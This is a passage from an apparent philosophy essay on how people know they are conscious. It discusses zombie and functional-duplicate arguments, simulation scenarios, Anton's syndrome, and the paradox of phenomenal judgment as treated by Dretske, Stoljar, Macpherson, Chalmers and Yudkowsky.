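Shoemaker's problem arises only if ersatz pain is possible. Dretske's problem comes from a view about what perception makes us aware of, and it does not depend on the idea of a functional duplicate. His zombies need only have bodies similar to ours and the same world around them.

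If functionalism is true and no functional duplicate could lack experience, the threat Shoemaker described is removed, but ruling out duplicates is still not how the father in the living room knows that he sees his son. Dretske doubted that readers who thought zombies impossible knew they were conscious for that reason. In the later paper, he also argued that functionalism does not explain this knowledge in another way. Chickens and babies are aware of things without believing that they are, so the causal role of awareness cannot include causing that belief.

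An answer to Dretske might also leave Shoemaker's problem unsolved. If the brain had a monitor that detected when a person was seeing something and caused them to judge that they were, the judgment would depend on something that is not in the scene and that a crude robot would lack. That might be enough to explain how people know that they see. But a functional duplicate would have a monitor that played the same role, so the duplicate would make the same judgment.

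### Knowing without evidence

In *The Epistemology of Pain*, Dretske tentatively suggested that anyone who understands what awareness is can tell when they are aware of something, because otherwise they would not have the concept, just as someone who could never pick out red things by looking might not have the concept of red. He admitted that this leaves the problem of showing that anyone has the concept. If we insisted that nobody has the concept of marriage unless they are infallible about whether they are married, everyone who believed they were married would be right, but it would be hard to show that anyone had the concept. He still counted this as some progress, because it suggests asking how people come to *think* they are in pain before asking how they know it.

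Stoljar thinks the question "How do you know?" conflates two requests, one for evidence and one for an explanation. He borrows an example from J. L. Austin, in which someone says there is a bittern at the bottom of the garden. Asked how they know, they might mention its booming call, which is evidence. They might also say they grew up in the fens, which explains how they can recognize a bittern. That explanation can be correct even if the person is unaware of it and believes they grew up in the tropics.

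Stoljar then explains how he knows that he is watching his son. He is watching him, understands the question, has asked it seriously and is not too distracted to answer. People in that position are rationally required, at least for the most part, to know what they are seeing, and he is rational enough to comply. If someone insists on evidence, he can only repeat that he is watching his son. Dretske had dismissed that kind of answer by saying that "we can't do epistemology by stamping our feet." Stoljar replies that a lack of independent evidence is normally an embarrassment, but not when someone reached the belief by following a requirement of rationality.

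Stoljar arrives at a *rational* requirement by ruling out two alternatives. If the link between seeing and knowing were only a law of human psychology, then in a world without that law, someone just as rational could see his son, ask himself whether he did, and still not know. Stoljar finds this very implausible. But the link cannot be absolutely necessary either, since God could presumably remove the belief and leave the seeing. A requirement of rationality falls between these, because people can break it, but only by being irrational. Stoljar imagines George, a quiz show contestant who gets nearly every question on Russian literature wrong. George may not have read enough. But if the questions were about his own current mental states, and he could not say whether he saw his son or had a tingle in his elbow, a lack of reading would not explain his failure. If he understood the questions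 and was paying attention, he would have to be irrational.

The main difficulty is that Stoljar's explanation starts from the fact that the person is seeing something. It covers conscious people, and he says he has not yet considered people who make the judgment mistakenly, as an unconscious duplicate would. If George were good at the quiz, his functional duplicate would give the same answers, and nobody watching would call it irrational. Ramm similarly objects that evidence one has only in the good case does not help someone who does not know which case they are in. Stoljar can fairly answer that Dretske granted that we know. His explanation is therefore a good reply to Dretske, but it is incomplete because he does not try to say why rationality requires people to be experts on their own minds.

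Dretske himself moved toward the more sceptical view that introspection gives people knowledge of what they think, but not of the fact that they think it. He compared this to having a journal promise to publish everything he writes. He knows *what* the journal is publishing because he knows what he has just written, but he knows *that* the journal is publishing it only because of the promise. Roche and Roche, in *Dretske on self-knowledge and contrastive focus*, defend this view as at least consistent.

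In *How I know I am not a Zombie*, Grundmann argues that Dretske's own theories of mind and knowledge do not lead to this scepticism. Dretske holds that an inner state represents something because of its history. For example, a state in frogs' brains used to occur when flies went past, and it came to trigger snapping because snapping then caught food. Without that history, the state would neither represent flies nor trigger snapping. Grundmann uses a definition on which a sign carries the information that something is so if the sign would have been absent otherwise. He concludes that the state's present role carries the information that the state represents something. He argues that a belief based on this information can be knowledge even if the person is not conscious of the information.

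One might object that lightning striking a swamp could by chance assemble a functional duplicate of a person that has no history. Grundmann answers that only the closest alternatives matter. If distant ones mattered too, our eyes would carry no information about tables, because an evil demon could produce the same experiences. He also gives a quicker argument based on Robert Nozick's account of knowledge, on which, roughly, a person knows something if their belief is true and they would not hold it if it were false. A creature with no mind has no beliefs, so it cannot wrongly believe that it has a mind.

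The problem with Grundmann's reply is that his zombies have no mental life at all. He and several other philosophers had suggested a similar reply to Dretske at a conference in Bielefeld. Dretske answered in a note that believing you have beliefs guarantees that you do, but believing you have *experiences* does not, if there could be creatures with beliefs and no experience. He also denied that a belief is knowledge just because it could not be false. If some obscure physical condition is necessary for life, anyone who believes that it holds must be right, since they are alive to believe it, but they may have no idea why. The first objection is more serious here, because the roles of inner states cannot by themselves distinguish a person from a functional duplicate. Grundmann would have to add that unconscious duplicates are as remote a possibility as the creature from the swamp.

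### Awareness as a lamp

Ramm accepts that we cannot attend to our own awareness as we attend to a tree, but thinks we are still aware of it in the background, as we can hear the hum of an air conditioner while attending to something else. The idea comes from Advaita Vedanta, a school of Hindu philosophy, and Buddhist philosophers held a similar view. They compared awareness to a lamp, which lights up both itself and the things around it, so nobody needs a second lamp to see it.

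The argument that people are implicitly aware of their own awareness starts from the premise that they know directly that they are aware. This requires them to be aware of their awareness either explicitly, by attending to it, or implicitly. They cannot attend to it, so they must be aware of it implicitly. Ramm adds that awareness must have a character of its own, distinct from any color, sound or feeling. The green that someone sees when looking at a leaf seems to belong to the leaf, and a zombie might detect that green without experiencing it. If awareness has its own character, people's knowledge that they are aware can rest on something that does not seem to be a property of the world.

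Stoljar's account shows a gap in this argument. If a rational person can know that they are seeing something just by being rational and seeing it, their knowledge is direct but does not depend on any awareness of awareness, explicit or implicit. In *Is There a Persuasive Argument for an Inner Awareness Theory of Consciousness?*, Stoljar reviews the main arguments that every conscious state involves awareness of that state, and finds none persuasive. Giustina defends the idea against him in *Nature Does Not Yet Say No to Inner Awareness*. In *The Lamp that Illuminates Itself*, Silins (2026) accepts the comparison with a lamp but concedes that a traditional argument for it is far from decisive. According to that argument, if each conscious state needed a further conscious state to reveal it, the series would never end, so conscious states must reveal themselves. But the further state might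 not be conscious, and then the series could stop.

Ramm also considers a zombie with "proto-self-luminous states", which repeats the move from pain to protopain, this time for awareness itself. Such a zombie could be as convinced as anyone that it was conscious. Ramm answers that transparency gave us a reason to think a zombie might share the apparent properties of the leaf, but we have little reason to think it shares anything like the character of awareness. This is a reasonable answer to Dretske, whose argument depends on what we have in common with zombies when we look at the world. It is weaker against a functional duplicate, which would also report a constant background sense of being aware and insist that this was unlike any color or sound. Ramm has to hold that the person's report is justified and the duplicate's is not, because only the person is acquainted with the character of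 awareness.

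## Whether the possibility of error is enough to remove knowledge

If people can know that there is a table in the room even though they could have hallucinated one, they may also be able to know that they have experience even though an unconscious duplicate would be wrong about it. Philosophers have proposed several standards for deciding which possible errors rule out knowledge. Sensitivity, safety and reliability are among the best known, and they give different results for the belief "I have experience."

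A belief is sensitive if the person would not have held it had it been false. Nozick's account of knowledge, which Grundmann used against Dretske, relies on this condition. To apply it, we consider the smallest change that would make the belief false. For the belief that one has experience, that change would, for most people, be falling into a dreamless sleep. A person in dreamless sleep judges nothing, so the belief seems to be sensitive.

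That answer is too easy because it doesn't consider a duplicate. Nozick also required that the person use the same method in the imagined case, and a sleeper uses no method. If the method is the series of causal steps from an injury to the judgment, the same steps without experience would still produce the judgment, so the belief is not sensitive. If the method is attending to an experience, nobody can use it without having one, so it can never lead to a false belief that one has experience. As with the stopped clock, the result depends on how one describes the method.

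The sensitivity requirement also implies that nobody can know they are not an unconscious duplicate, because if they were one, they would still believe they were not. A person might then know that they have experience without being able to know that they are not an unconscious duplicate, even though the second plainly follows from the first. Similarly, a person might know that they have hands without being able to know that they are not a handless brain in a vat. Many philosophers have given up sensitivity as a requirement for this reason.

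A belief is safe if the person could not easily have held it falsely. Macpherson gives a common definition using possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. A person knows something only if it is true in every close world in which they believe it, and a world is close if it differs little from the actual one. Someone looking at a table can know that it is there as long as they were in no danger of hallucinating one. Errors in distant worlds do not count, so a person could also know that they are not an unconscious duplicate.

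A method is reliable if it usually gets things right. A thermometer that reads correctly 99 times in 100 is reliable even though it can fail. According to reliabilism, a belief can be knowledge if a similarly reliable method produced it. If only people ever ask themselves whether they have experience, and people do have it, their method almost always gives the right answer.

### Near and distant duplicates

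A physical duplicate without experience would need different laws of nature, so it could exist only in distant possible worlds, and the belief "I have experience" is safe from errors of this kind. The belief is also reliable, because no such duplicates exist in the actual world to hold it falsely. If either safety or reliability is enough for knowledge, the mere possibility of such duplicates does not remove that knowledge, and Shoemaker's linking premise is false for physical duplicates.

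A computer could simulate someone's neurons without any change in the laws of nature. Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, cites an estimate, based on the number of synapses and how often they fire, that emulating a human brain would take 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second. The largest supercomputers already exceed this rate, but simulating the inner workings of each synapse would take more operations. Nobody has the detailed record of a brain that such a program would need.

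The simulation would not have to be exact. Chalmers (2024), in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, points out that biological noise constantly changes the timing of neurons, so a program that matched the brain only to within that noise could still behave like a human being. Even if it were not a strict duplicate of anyone, it would make the mistake the sceptic worries about if it judged that it had experience when it had none.

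The possibility of error is a bigger problem for biological naturalists who accept unconscious functional duplicates than for some dualists. Chalmers, a dualist, expects any functional duplicate under the actual laws to have experience, so for him the duplicates that wrongly believe they have experience exist only in distant worlds. These biological naturalists have to place them in worlds with the same physics as ours.

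However, a world can share our laws and still be distant. The laws allow a fair coin to land heads a thousand times in a row, but nobody needs to plan for it. Nor could a particular person easily have turned out to be a computer in a laboratory. If the computer makes a false judgment, the mistake is the computer's, not the person's. A hardware-level theorist can therefore say that people make this judgment with living brains, that they would still have living brains in every close world where they made it, and that the judgment is safe. For now, this is a fairly good reply. It would be weaker if surgeons could replace someone's neurons with chips one at a time, because the person's own judgment might then outlast their experience.

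The same theorist can defend the reliability of introspection by treating introspection that runs on neurons and introspection that runs on a computer as different methods. The distinction is not arbitrary for someone who thinks that whether the judgment is true depends on the hardware. But nobody can tell by introspection which method they are using, because a simulated person would also believe that they had neurons.

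### One conscious person and 999 duplicates

Duplicates that actually exist raise a further problem. In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, Elga (2002) argues that if Dr. Evil learns that someone has made a duplicate of him, he should be exactly as confident that he is the duplicate as that he is Dr. Evil. Elga distinguishes ordinary sceptical hypotheses from self-locating ones, which concern who or where one is in the world. One can dismiss a world of zombies as very unlikely, but that reply is not available to someone who already knows that the duplicates exist and is asking only whether they are one of them.

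Schneider and Olum (2013), in *Anomalous Observers in the Subjectively Identical Reference Class*, describe a case in which you know that someone will copy your brain state into 100 computer simulations while you sleep tonight. They think that when you wake, you should put the odds at 100 to 1 that you are a simulation. They assume that a faithful simulation of a person is conscious. Suppose instead that there are 999 simulations, that a hardware-level theory is true, and that none of the simulations has any experience. In the morning, one person and 999 unconscious duplicates wake up in what they all take to be the same bedroom, and all 1,000 judge "I am conscious." How confident should the person be that this judgment is true?

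Suppose that the judgment is the only evidence. Before taking it into account, the person has no reason to pick out any one of the 1,000, so the odds that they are the conscious one are 1 to 999. The effect of evidence on the odds depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A conscious person is certain to make the judgment, and so is an unconscious duplicate, so the likelihood ratio is 1/1 = 1. Then:

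new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio = 1/999 × 1 = 1/999

The probability is still 1 in 1,000, or 0.1%. Thinking harder does not change it, because all 1,000 would also judge "I have checked carefully and I am certain." That judgment therefore also has a likelihood ratio of 1, and repeating it makes no difference. To become 99% confident, the person would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 98,901.

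The answer changes if experience can itself be evidence. Suppose the person wakes with a headache and counts the pain itself as evidence, not just the judgment that it hurts. No unconscious duplicate has any pain, so the probability of this evidence is zero for all 999 of them. The person can then be certain of being the conscious one, even among a billion duplicates.

So a lot depends on whether the headache is evidence in this way. Chalmers offers a comparison in the *Online Appendices for Reality+*, a supplement to his book about virtual worlds. Suppose you learn that only one zoo zebra in ten is real and that the others are perfect holograms. You then visit a zoo and see a real zebra. Some philosophers would count the zebra itself as part of your evidence, but Chalmers thinks you should still be 90% confident that you are looking at a hologram. You can't tell the real zebra from a hologram,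 so what you know about the proportion of holograms outweighs its presence.

If a person's pain is like the zebra, the number of duplicates matters and the answer stays at 0.1%. But the pain might instead be like the zebra's stripy *look*, which the visitor can be sure of whatever is behind the bars. Then the number of duplicates doesn't matter, because nothing like the pain occurs in them. Most people would say their pain is like the look, but their duplicates would say so too. Those who think the person is nevertheless right usually appeal to the person's acquaintance with the pain.

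Others have disputed the principle used to get from the number of duplicates to a degree of confidence. Weatherson (2003), in *Are You a Sim?*, objects that it assumes one's evidence is just as probable for a simulated being as for a human. Having no reason to think it more probable for one than for the other is not a reason to think it equally probable. Weatherson is discussing simulated people who do have experiences like ours, and suggests that even they might lack some of our evidence, because seeing a dagger may provide different evidence from merely seeming to see one. Someone who disagrees will probably say that evidence consists only of conscious experience, in which case the 999 unconscious duplicates have no evidence at all. Neither side has to accept the figure of 0.1%, which requires the much stronger claim that a person's evidence includes their judgments but not their experiences.

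Bostrom defends the use of numbers by pointing out that if everyone bets that they belong to the larger group, almost everyone wins. In the example, 999 would win by betting that they were unconscious. But functional duplicates in the same circumstances have to place the same bet, so the conscious person can win only if the other 999 lose. The rule "trust your experience" therefore gives the wrong answer for most of the group but the right answer for anyone who has experience. Counting winners shows the best bet for someone who cannot tell which they are, but the sceptic and their opponents disagree about whether the conscious person can tell.

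One can also avoid the figure of 0.1% by leaving the duplicates out of the group. Schneider and Olum reason only about observers, by which they mean "any conscious agent." There is only one conscious agent in the bedrooms, so the person is certain to be that one. A possible justification is that there is nothing it is like to be an unconscious duplicate, so nobody could find themselves being one.

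This works less well if the person excludes the duplicates because they know that they are conscious, since the sceptic questions that knowledge. According to Schneider and Olum, the observers in the group cannot tell themselves apart and have the same experiences. Conscious copies meet both conditions. An unconscious duplicate has no experiences, but its reasoning would never lead it to conclude that it was not the person.

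Schneider and Olum also found that once they let simulations into the group, they had no clear criterion for excluding a second computer that only copies each state of the first, or even a magnetic tape that stores the states without running anything. A hardware-level theory at least offers a criterion, since a tape has neither living cells nor the causal structure that integrated information theory requires.

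### Unconscious people in the simulation argument

The example may not be purely imaginary if Bostrom's simulation argument is right. Bostrom argues that if advanced civilizations run very many detailed simulations of their ancestors, most people with experiences like ours are simulated, so we should think we probably are too. The argument assumes that a program has experience if it copies a brain's computations closely enough, which hardware-level theorists deny.

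Chalmers lists the impossibility of conscious simulations among his "sim blockers," or reasons why most beings like us might not be simulated. In *Zombies in the Basement?*, Barta (2024) quotes him as writing that if simulations cannot be conscious, our consciousness "rules out the pure simulation hypothesis from ..." (In a pure simulation, the brain is simulated as well as the world around it.) *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (2019) makes a similar point about simulators who leave experience out because it takes a lot of computation and has no practical use. If most simulated people are zombies, having experience is a reason to think one lives in the real world.

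Both arguments use experience as evidence without explaining how it can be. Suppose that people have only their judgments as evidence, and that unconscious simulations vastly outnumber biological people. Reasoning from those numbers, a hardware-level theorist would have to conclude that they probably have no experience. This is more alarming than Bostrom's conclusion that we might be simulated people with real experiences. If experience *is* evidence, the same theorist can rule out being a pure simulation by having a headache. A functionalist can't rule it out this way, because on their view a simulated person would feel the headache too.

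Most people are not certain of either theory. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Simulation Scenarios*, gives a probability of 10% to the view that conscious humanlike simulations are possible. Suppose someone agrees, and so starts out 90% confident that simulated people are unconscious, and also knows that there are 999 simulated people for each biological one. Suppose too that they should treat themselves as a random member of a group that includes the simulated people. Only one member in 1,000 has experience if simulated people are unconscious, but every member does if they are conscious. Having experience is then a thousand times more probable if simulated people are conscious, so the person's confidence that they are unconscious should drop from 90% to about 0.9%. If the group includes only conscious beings, every member has experience either way, and the person's confidence stays at 90%. A hardware-level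 theorist therefore has a strong motive for leaving the duplicates out, since otherwise having any experience, even a headache, could count heavily against their theory.

Even if experience is evidence, "I have experience" does not imply "I am not a simulation" without a theory of which hardware can support experience. *Against Self-Location* (2024) notes that someone who says they are certain they are not a simulation might mean either that they are one of the unsimulated observers or that experiences like theirs are incompatible with being a simulation. One could accept the second claim on impersonal grounds, from a theory of what simulations can experience. Barta argues that it is just as reasonable to consider a theory on which only silicon has experience, so that the biological people who run the simulations are the zombies. Most hardware-level theories also imply that a living brain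 connected to a simulated world would have experience. In *Innocence Lost*, Dainton (2002) argues that the simulation argument applies even if computers cannot sustain consciousness.

### Blind people who say they can see

Unconscious duplicates are hypothetical, but some neurological patients sincerely report experiences that they may not have. People with Anton's syndrome are blind, often after brain damage, but say that they can see. When they fail to identify something in front of them, they may blame dim light, the wrong glasses or their own inattention.

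Goldenberg, Müllbacher and Nowak published conversations with one such patient, H. S., in 1995, and Macpherson reproduces parts of them. H. S. correctly told the doctor that he was wearing a white coat, but she seems to have relied on what doctors usually wear. He then held a black fan in front of his face and asked what she could see. She said she could see his face and eyes, that he had a tan and a normal haircut, and that she thought he wore no glasses but was not sure. When he opened and shut a pair of scissors, she asked whether they were scissors, and admitted that she saw them only vaguely and had guessed a little. He silently hid them under the table and asked what she could see of them now. She described the handles at the top and the cutting part below, and said she was seeing this.

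H. S. was clearly wrong about seeing the scissors, but it is much less clear whether she was wrong about her own experience. The most common explanation is that patients with Anton's syndrome have some visual experience, perhaps like picturing something, and that faulty reasoning keeps them from rejecting the idea that they are seeing. If so, H. S. was right that she was having a visual experience and wrong only about where it came from. She said that her sensations were unlike normal vision, but refused to accept that they were only mental images.

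Macpherson prefers the explanation that the patients have no visual experience and confabulate, meaning that they make false reports without intending to deceive. One of her reasons comes from Charles Bonnet syndrome, in which people have vivid visual hallucinations, often because they have lost their sight. In a 1996 study, 49 of these patients (82%) said they had always known immediately that what they saw was unreal. So having visual experiences is not enough to make a blind person believe they can see. This is not a strong objection to the common explanation, which already includes a fault in reasoning that most Charles Bonnet patients do not have.

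Macpherson's other reasons concern H. S.'s reports. H. S. said she saw the doctor's eyes but could not say whether there were glasses in front of them, and her descriptions followed sounds, general knowledge and leading questions. Macpherson argues that if H. S.'s visual experience was really changing with everything she heard, she should have found this bizarre and said so. That would be true of ordinary sight, but mental images do change in this way. Someone who hears about a pair of scissors will often picture a pair. Mental images may also leave out details such as glasses. The conversations therefore seem to fit imagery mistaken for sight about as well as they fit confabulation. Macpherson does not regard her reasons as conclusive.

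If Macpherson is right, people can, under the actual laws of nature, sincerely and confidently report a kind of experience they lack. This counts against the idea that such reports are always true. It does not show that someone could be wrong about whether they have any experience at all, because H. S. could presumably still hear the doctor and feel the chair. She was also far from a functional duplicate of a sighted person, since the doctor could show that something was wrong using only a fan. Errors of this kind hardly affect the general reliability of introspection, because they are rare and result from brain damage.

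### A judgment that contains the experience

Macpherson thinks that safety and reliability give only a conditional answer to the sceptic: a person knows they have experience if duplicates are distant enough or rare enough. Neither establishes whether duplicates are that distant or rare. She allows that a conditional answer may be the best anyone can give about tables, but she thinks she knows that she has experience whether or not she knows that such conditions hold.

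Macpherson also thinks that she could know she has experience even if the conditions did not hold. Suppose that she is the only conscious being on Earth, and that everyone else is a zombie who introspects just as she does. Introspection would then be wrong in almost every case, but she thinks that she could still know she has experience. By the same reasoning, so could the person who wakes up among 999 duplicates. She says that she has not argued for this intuition and that some philosophers may find it controversial. But if a poor overall record were enough to remove knowledge, a company could stop everyone from knowing that they were in pain by switching on enough machines in a warehouse, which seems strange.

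To explain how the lone conscious person could know, Macpherson proposes a disjunctive theory of introspection. It is named after a similar theory of perception, which she rejects. On that theory, seeing a table and hallucinating one are different kinds of mental state, even though the person hallucinating cannot tell. On Macpherson's theory, when someone in pain attends to it and judges that they have an experience, the pain is literally part of the judgment. That judgment cannot occur without the pain, so it cannot be false. A zombie is in a different state, which she calls a pseudo-judgment. It leads the zombie to say the same words, and the zombie cannot tell it from a real judgment by reflection.

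A sceptic will ask how people know that their judgments are real and not pseudo-judgments. Macpherson answers that they can introspect again, and that the pain is then part of the new judgment too, whereas a zombie can only form another pseudo-judgment. She denies that the zombie's inability to tell the difference puts the person in an equally bad position. Someone who is very drunk may be unable to tell that they are not sober, but a sober person can often tell that they are sober. Similarly, someone who is dreaming may be unable to tell that they are not awake, but this doesn't stop someone who is awake from knowing that they are.

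These cases show that a person in one state can tell which state they are in even though someone in the other state cannot. They are less helpful about functional duplicates. Alcohol and sleep impair thinking, which explains why drunks and dreamers make mistakes that sober and wakeful people avoid. A functional duplicate reasons exactly as well as the person does and would pass every test the person passes. It lacks only the experience, so Macpherson needs the presence of an experience in a judgment to be enough by itself to put the person in a better position to know.

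Macpherson's theory denies that H. S. judged that she was having a visual experience, which may also seem odd. On this theory, H. S. could entertain the thought, since people can think about experiences they are not having, but she could not judge it to be true. Macpherson compares this to the thought "I do not exist," which some philosophers think a person can entertain but not believe. Macpherson also offers a milder version, on which pseudo-judgments count as judgments but differ in kind from those that contain an experience. The choice between the two versions seems to make little difference, and the milder one fits better with how people ordinarily talk about patients like H. S.

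Macpherson concludes that Shoemaker was right that some zombies are impossible but wrong about others. If the role of pain includes causing a real judgment that one has an experience, nothing without experience could have a state with that role, so these "unlimited" zombies are impossible, as Shoemaker said. But one can also describe the role more abstractly, so that pain causes some inner state which then causes the words "I'm in pain." A zombie could have a state with this role, because the inner state could be a pseudo-judgment. Macpherson calls such zombies "limited." She thinks they are possible but do not threaten anyone's knowledge. Shoemaker had drawn a similar distinction in 1981.

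Macpherson agrees with Shoemaker that unlimited zombies are impossible, but this does little to threaten the hardware-level theorist's view. She rules them out because she counts something as a real judgment only if it contains an experience. Her theory doesn't rule out an unconscious computer simulation of someone's neurons, which would be a limited zombie, with pseudo-judgments wherever the person has judgments. A hardware-level theorist can accept all of this and still reject Shoemaker's linking premise, if they can explain why having the pain inside the judgment gives the person knowledge.

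## Physical duplicates and the paradox of phenomenal judgment

Hardware-level theorists can point to the difference in material between a person and a computer that simulates their neurons, but there is no such difference between a person and their physical duplicate. If the duplicate could lack experience, then nothing physical would distinguish a person who knows they have experience from a duplicate that is wrong about having it.

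### A complete physical cause

The problem starts from causal closure, the principle that every physical event has a physical explanation, apart from a little quantum randomness. Saying or typing "I am conscious" is a physical event. In the essay *Zombies! Zombies?* (Read the Sequences, 2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky traces a philosopher's typing of the word "zombie" back from the keys to the muscles, nerves, spinal cord and motor cortex, and then to less well understood parts of the brain. If causal closure holds, nothing outside physics causes any step in this chain.

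If experience is something beyond the physical world, it seems to have no effect on physical events. Chalmers describes an argument for this in *The Conscious Mind*. The argument starts with a world physically identical to ours but without experience. Every event in that world still has its cause, which cannot be an experience. The same events happen in our world with the same physical causes, so experience makes no difference to them here either. Epiphenomenalists accept this conclusion and hold that experience has physical causes but no physical effects. Yetter-Chappell (2022), in *Dualism all the way down*, gives the example of a mosquito bite. The state of the brain causes an itch and also sends the signals that make the hand scratch, but the itch does not move the hand.

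For most behavior, Chalmers finds this merely counterintuitive. We can explain why someone reaches for a book just by saying that their brain has registered where the book is. Judgments about experience trouble him more. People judge that there is water in front of them partly because there is water in front of them, but beliefs about UFOs arguably have explanations that involve no UFOs, and we do not usually count such beliefs as knowledge. On the epiphenomenalist's view, the judgment "I am in pain" also has an explanation that does not involve the pain.

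Chalmers imagines a physical duplicate of himself that has no consciousness but still writes a book about its mysteries. The duplicate professes a love of deep greens and purples and argues with zombie materialists, who are right about their world. It behaves as if it felt sorry for its own zombie twin, who worries about consciousness but has none. Whatever explains the duplicate's book also explains Chalmers's own.

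One might object that lower-level explanations never make higher-level facts irrelevant. Physicists can explain a gas's behavior by its molecules without mentioning temperature, but the temperature still matters. Chalmers replies that the facts about the molecules imply the temperature, so the molecular explanation includes it under another description. Similarly, explaining a man's wish for a girlfriend by saying that he is male and unmarried doesn't make it irrelevant that he is a bachelor. But if zombies are possible, the physical facts do not imply experience. A physicalist who thinks the physical facts do imply experience can treat pain the same way as temperature.

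### The argument from a shared mechanism

Chalmers thinks four claims are probably true: the physical world is causally closed, the physical facts settle which judgments people make, the physical facts do not logically imply any facts about experience, and people know they have experience. The first three imply that experience plays no part in explaining why people judge that they have it, which makes it hard to see how that judgment could be knowledge. Chalmers calls this problem the paradox of phenomenal judgment, using "phenomenal judgment" to mean a judgment related to experience.

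Yetter-Chappell sets out the argument as an attempted refutation of epiphenomenalism, following a version from Chalmers's *The Content and Epistemology of Phenomenal Belief* (2003):

1. If epiphenomenalism is true, a person with an itchy leg could have a physical duplicate without experience.
2. The duplicate scratches its leg, and the same brain processes make it say the same words, "Itchiness feels like this."
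3. So the duplicate has the same belief as the person, and the same mechanism produced it.
4. The duplicate's belief is false, and it is also unjustified.
5. If the same mechanism produced both beliefs and the duplicate's belief is unjustified, then the person's belief is unjustified too.
6. So if epiphenomenalism is true, the person's belief is unjustified.
7. But the person's belief is clearly justified.
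8. So epiphenomenalism is false.

Step 4 is open to question. Chalmers supports it by pointing out that the duplicate's judgments about experience are systematically false. But someone whom an evil demon deceives about tables is also systematically wrong, and many philosophers would say that this person's beliefs are justified because they reason as well as anyone could. If the duplicate's judgments are justified in the same way, the argument fails at step 4. This would not help the epiphenomenalist much, because the conscious person would be no more justified than the duplicate, and could still be right only by luck.

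Step 5 assumes that whether a belief is justified depends only on the mechanism that produced it, which is a stronger claim than that the person and the duplicate use the same method. Chalmers rejects this assumption because he thinks the experience itself justifies the belief, through the person's direct acquaintance with it.

A second version of the argument relies instead on the causal theory of knowledge that Shoemaker assumed. If that theory is true, no one can know about experiences that have no effects.

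### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky argues that Chalmers's answer does not explain how his book came to be right. Even if part of Chalmers is directly aware of experience, that part did not write the book, because only physical events moved the fingers that typed it. The physical system that did the writing, which Yudkowsky calls the "outer Chalmers," would write the same papers in a world without experience, so it has no good reason for what it writes. If our world does contain experience, then its papers "just happen to be perfectly right, by a separate and additional miracle."

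Yudkowsky compares this with a self-modifying AI that discovers that one of its parts writes "B" into memory whenever some condition holds. If the AI worked out how that part operates and concluded that it tended to write falsehoods, it would remove the part as a bug. He argues that if epiphenomenalism were true, the same AI would find a similar bug in Chalmers, a physical system that claims to have experience for reasons unconnected with experience. He thinks only epiphenomenalists face this problem. If experience is something in the brain, or an immaterial soul that acts on the brain, then it is among the causes of what people say about experience, and anyone who traces those causes far enough back will find it.

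He also thinks people can notice experience having an effect. When they attend to their own awareness, they begin to think "I am aware that I am aware," and can say it aloud. He illustrates the point with two black boxes that aliens leave in someone's house. The first seems to do nothing, but it absorbs light and has weight, so the owner can see it and say thank you for it. The second has no effects at all, so the owner doesn't know it is in the living room.

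The boxes are a good comparison only if experience is separate from the person, who has to detect it. Many of Yudkowsky's opponents deny this. But his question about the typing does not depend on the comparison. Even if a pain justifies the belief that one is in pain, this does not explain why the brain, which the pain never affects, produces a judgment that fits the pain. Chalmers accepts in *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness* that this worry about coincidence is distinct from the one about justification and harder to get rid of.

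### Laws that link the brain to experience

A dualist can reply that judgment and experience match because of the laws that Chalmers thinks connect brains with experience, rather than by luck each time. These laws ensure that pain normally accompanies the brain state that makes someone say "it hurts." We know many things in a similar way. Someone who sees lightning expects thunder and is usually right, although the thunder comes too late to cause the expectation. It is also misleading to say that the person would have spoken the same words without the pain. Under the actual laws, if the pain had been missing, the brain would have been in a different state, and the person would probably have said something else.

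However, it then seems lucky that the laws are as they are, as Chalmers concedes. Under other laws, the same brain processes might have produced no experience, or the processes that go with pain might have gone with pleasure.

Yetter-Chappell argues that some judgments about experience would be true whichever feelings our brain states produced. Suppose the brain state that now produces a feeling of cold produced a feeling of heat instead. She thinks the feeling is literally part of the thought about it, so the person would be attributing heat to themselves, and would be right. But she admits that this does not work for the judgment that pleasure feels good. If the laws linking brain states to feelings were unfortunate, someone could be in terrible pain and think it was good. She suggests that a benevolent God may have chosen the laws, or that laws that lead to true beliefs may be more probable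 from the start. Otherwise, she says, we can count ourselves lucky to have the laws we do, as we might with the physical laws.

All knowledge depends partly on luck of this kind. Eyes, for example, would be useless if light behaved differently. But people can test how light behaves, whereas no experiment could test whether any law connects brain states with experience, because a zombie scientist would get the same results.

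### Views on which experience does cause things

The match would be less surprising if experience helped cause the judgment. Descartes thought an immaterial mind acts on the brain, and the neurophysiologist John Eccles proposed that it does so by determining the outcomes of quantum events that physical laws leave open. Both views give up causal closure. Chalmers objects that quantum mechanics treats these events as entirely random, so a mind that steered them should leave a pattern that physicists could in principle detect. One could also simulate a brain with random numbers in place of the mind's decisions. If Eccles were right, the simulated person should behave less sensibly and might never say "I am seeing red now." Chalmers thinks such a difference in behavior is very unlikely.

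Chalmers also argues that the paradox would return even if Eccles were right that experience belongs to nonphysical "psychons" that act on the brain. One could describe everything psychons do to the brain without mentioning that they feel anything, and then imagine psychons that do the same things and feel nothing. If Chalmers is right, someone who traced the causes of the word "consciousness", as Yudkowsky suggests, and arrived at an immaterial soul would still have to ask whether the soul had any experience.

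Chalmers is more drawn to an idea from Bertrand Russell. Physics describes particles by what they do. A particle's mass, for instance, determines how readily forces accelerate it. This leaves open what the particle is like in itself. Its inner nature might be a kind of experience, or some simpler property that adds up to experience in a brain. Physics would then be a complete account of what particles do, but experience would produce the effects it describes, and a person's pain could help cause the judgment that they are in pain. A zombie would match the person in every respect that physics describes, but something other than experience would produce those effects. Some hardware-level theorists could say much the same about living tissue.

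In his later paper, Chalmers calls this type of view the most promising for both dualists and physicalists, but he thinks it leaves some luck in place. The structure of the brain's processes seems to explain the judgment almost completely, and it still looks lucky that experience, rather than something else, fills that structure. The philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch has proposed that experiences are causal powers by nature. On a strong version of her view, only experience could play the causal roles that lead to these judgments. This would remove the coincidence, but it would also make zombies impossible, so the dualist would agree with Shoemaker about them.

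### A thinker who is more than a brain

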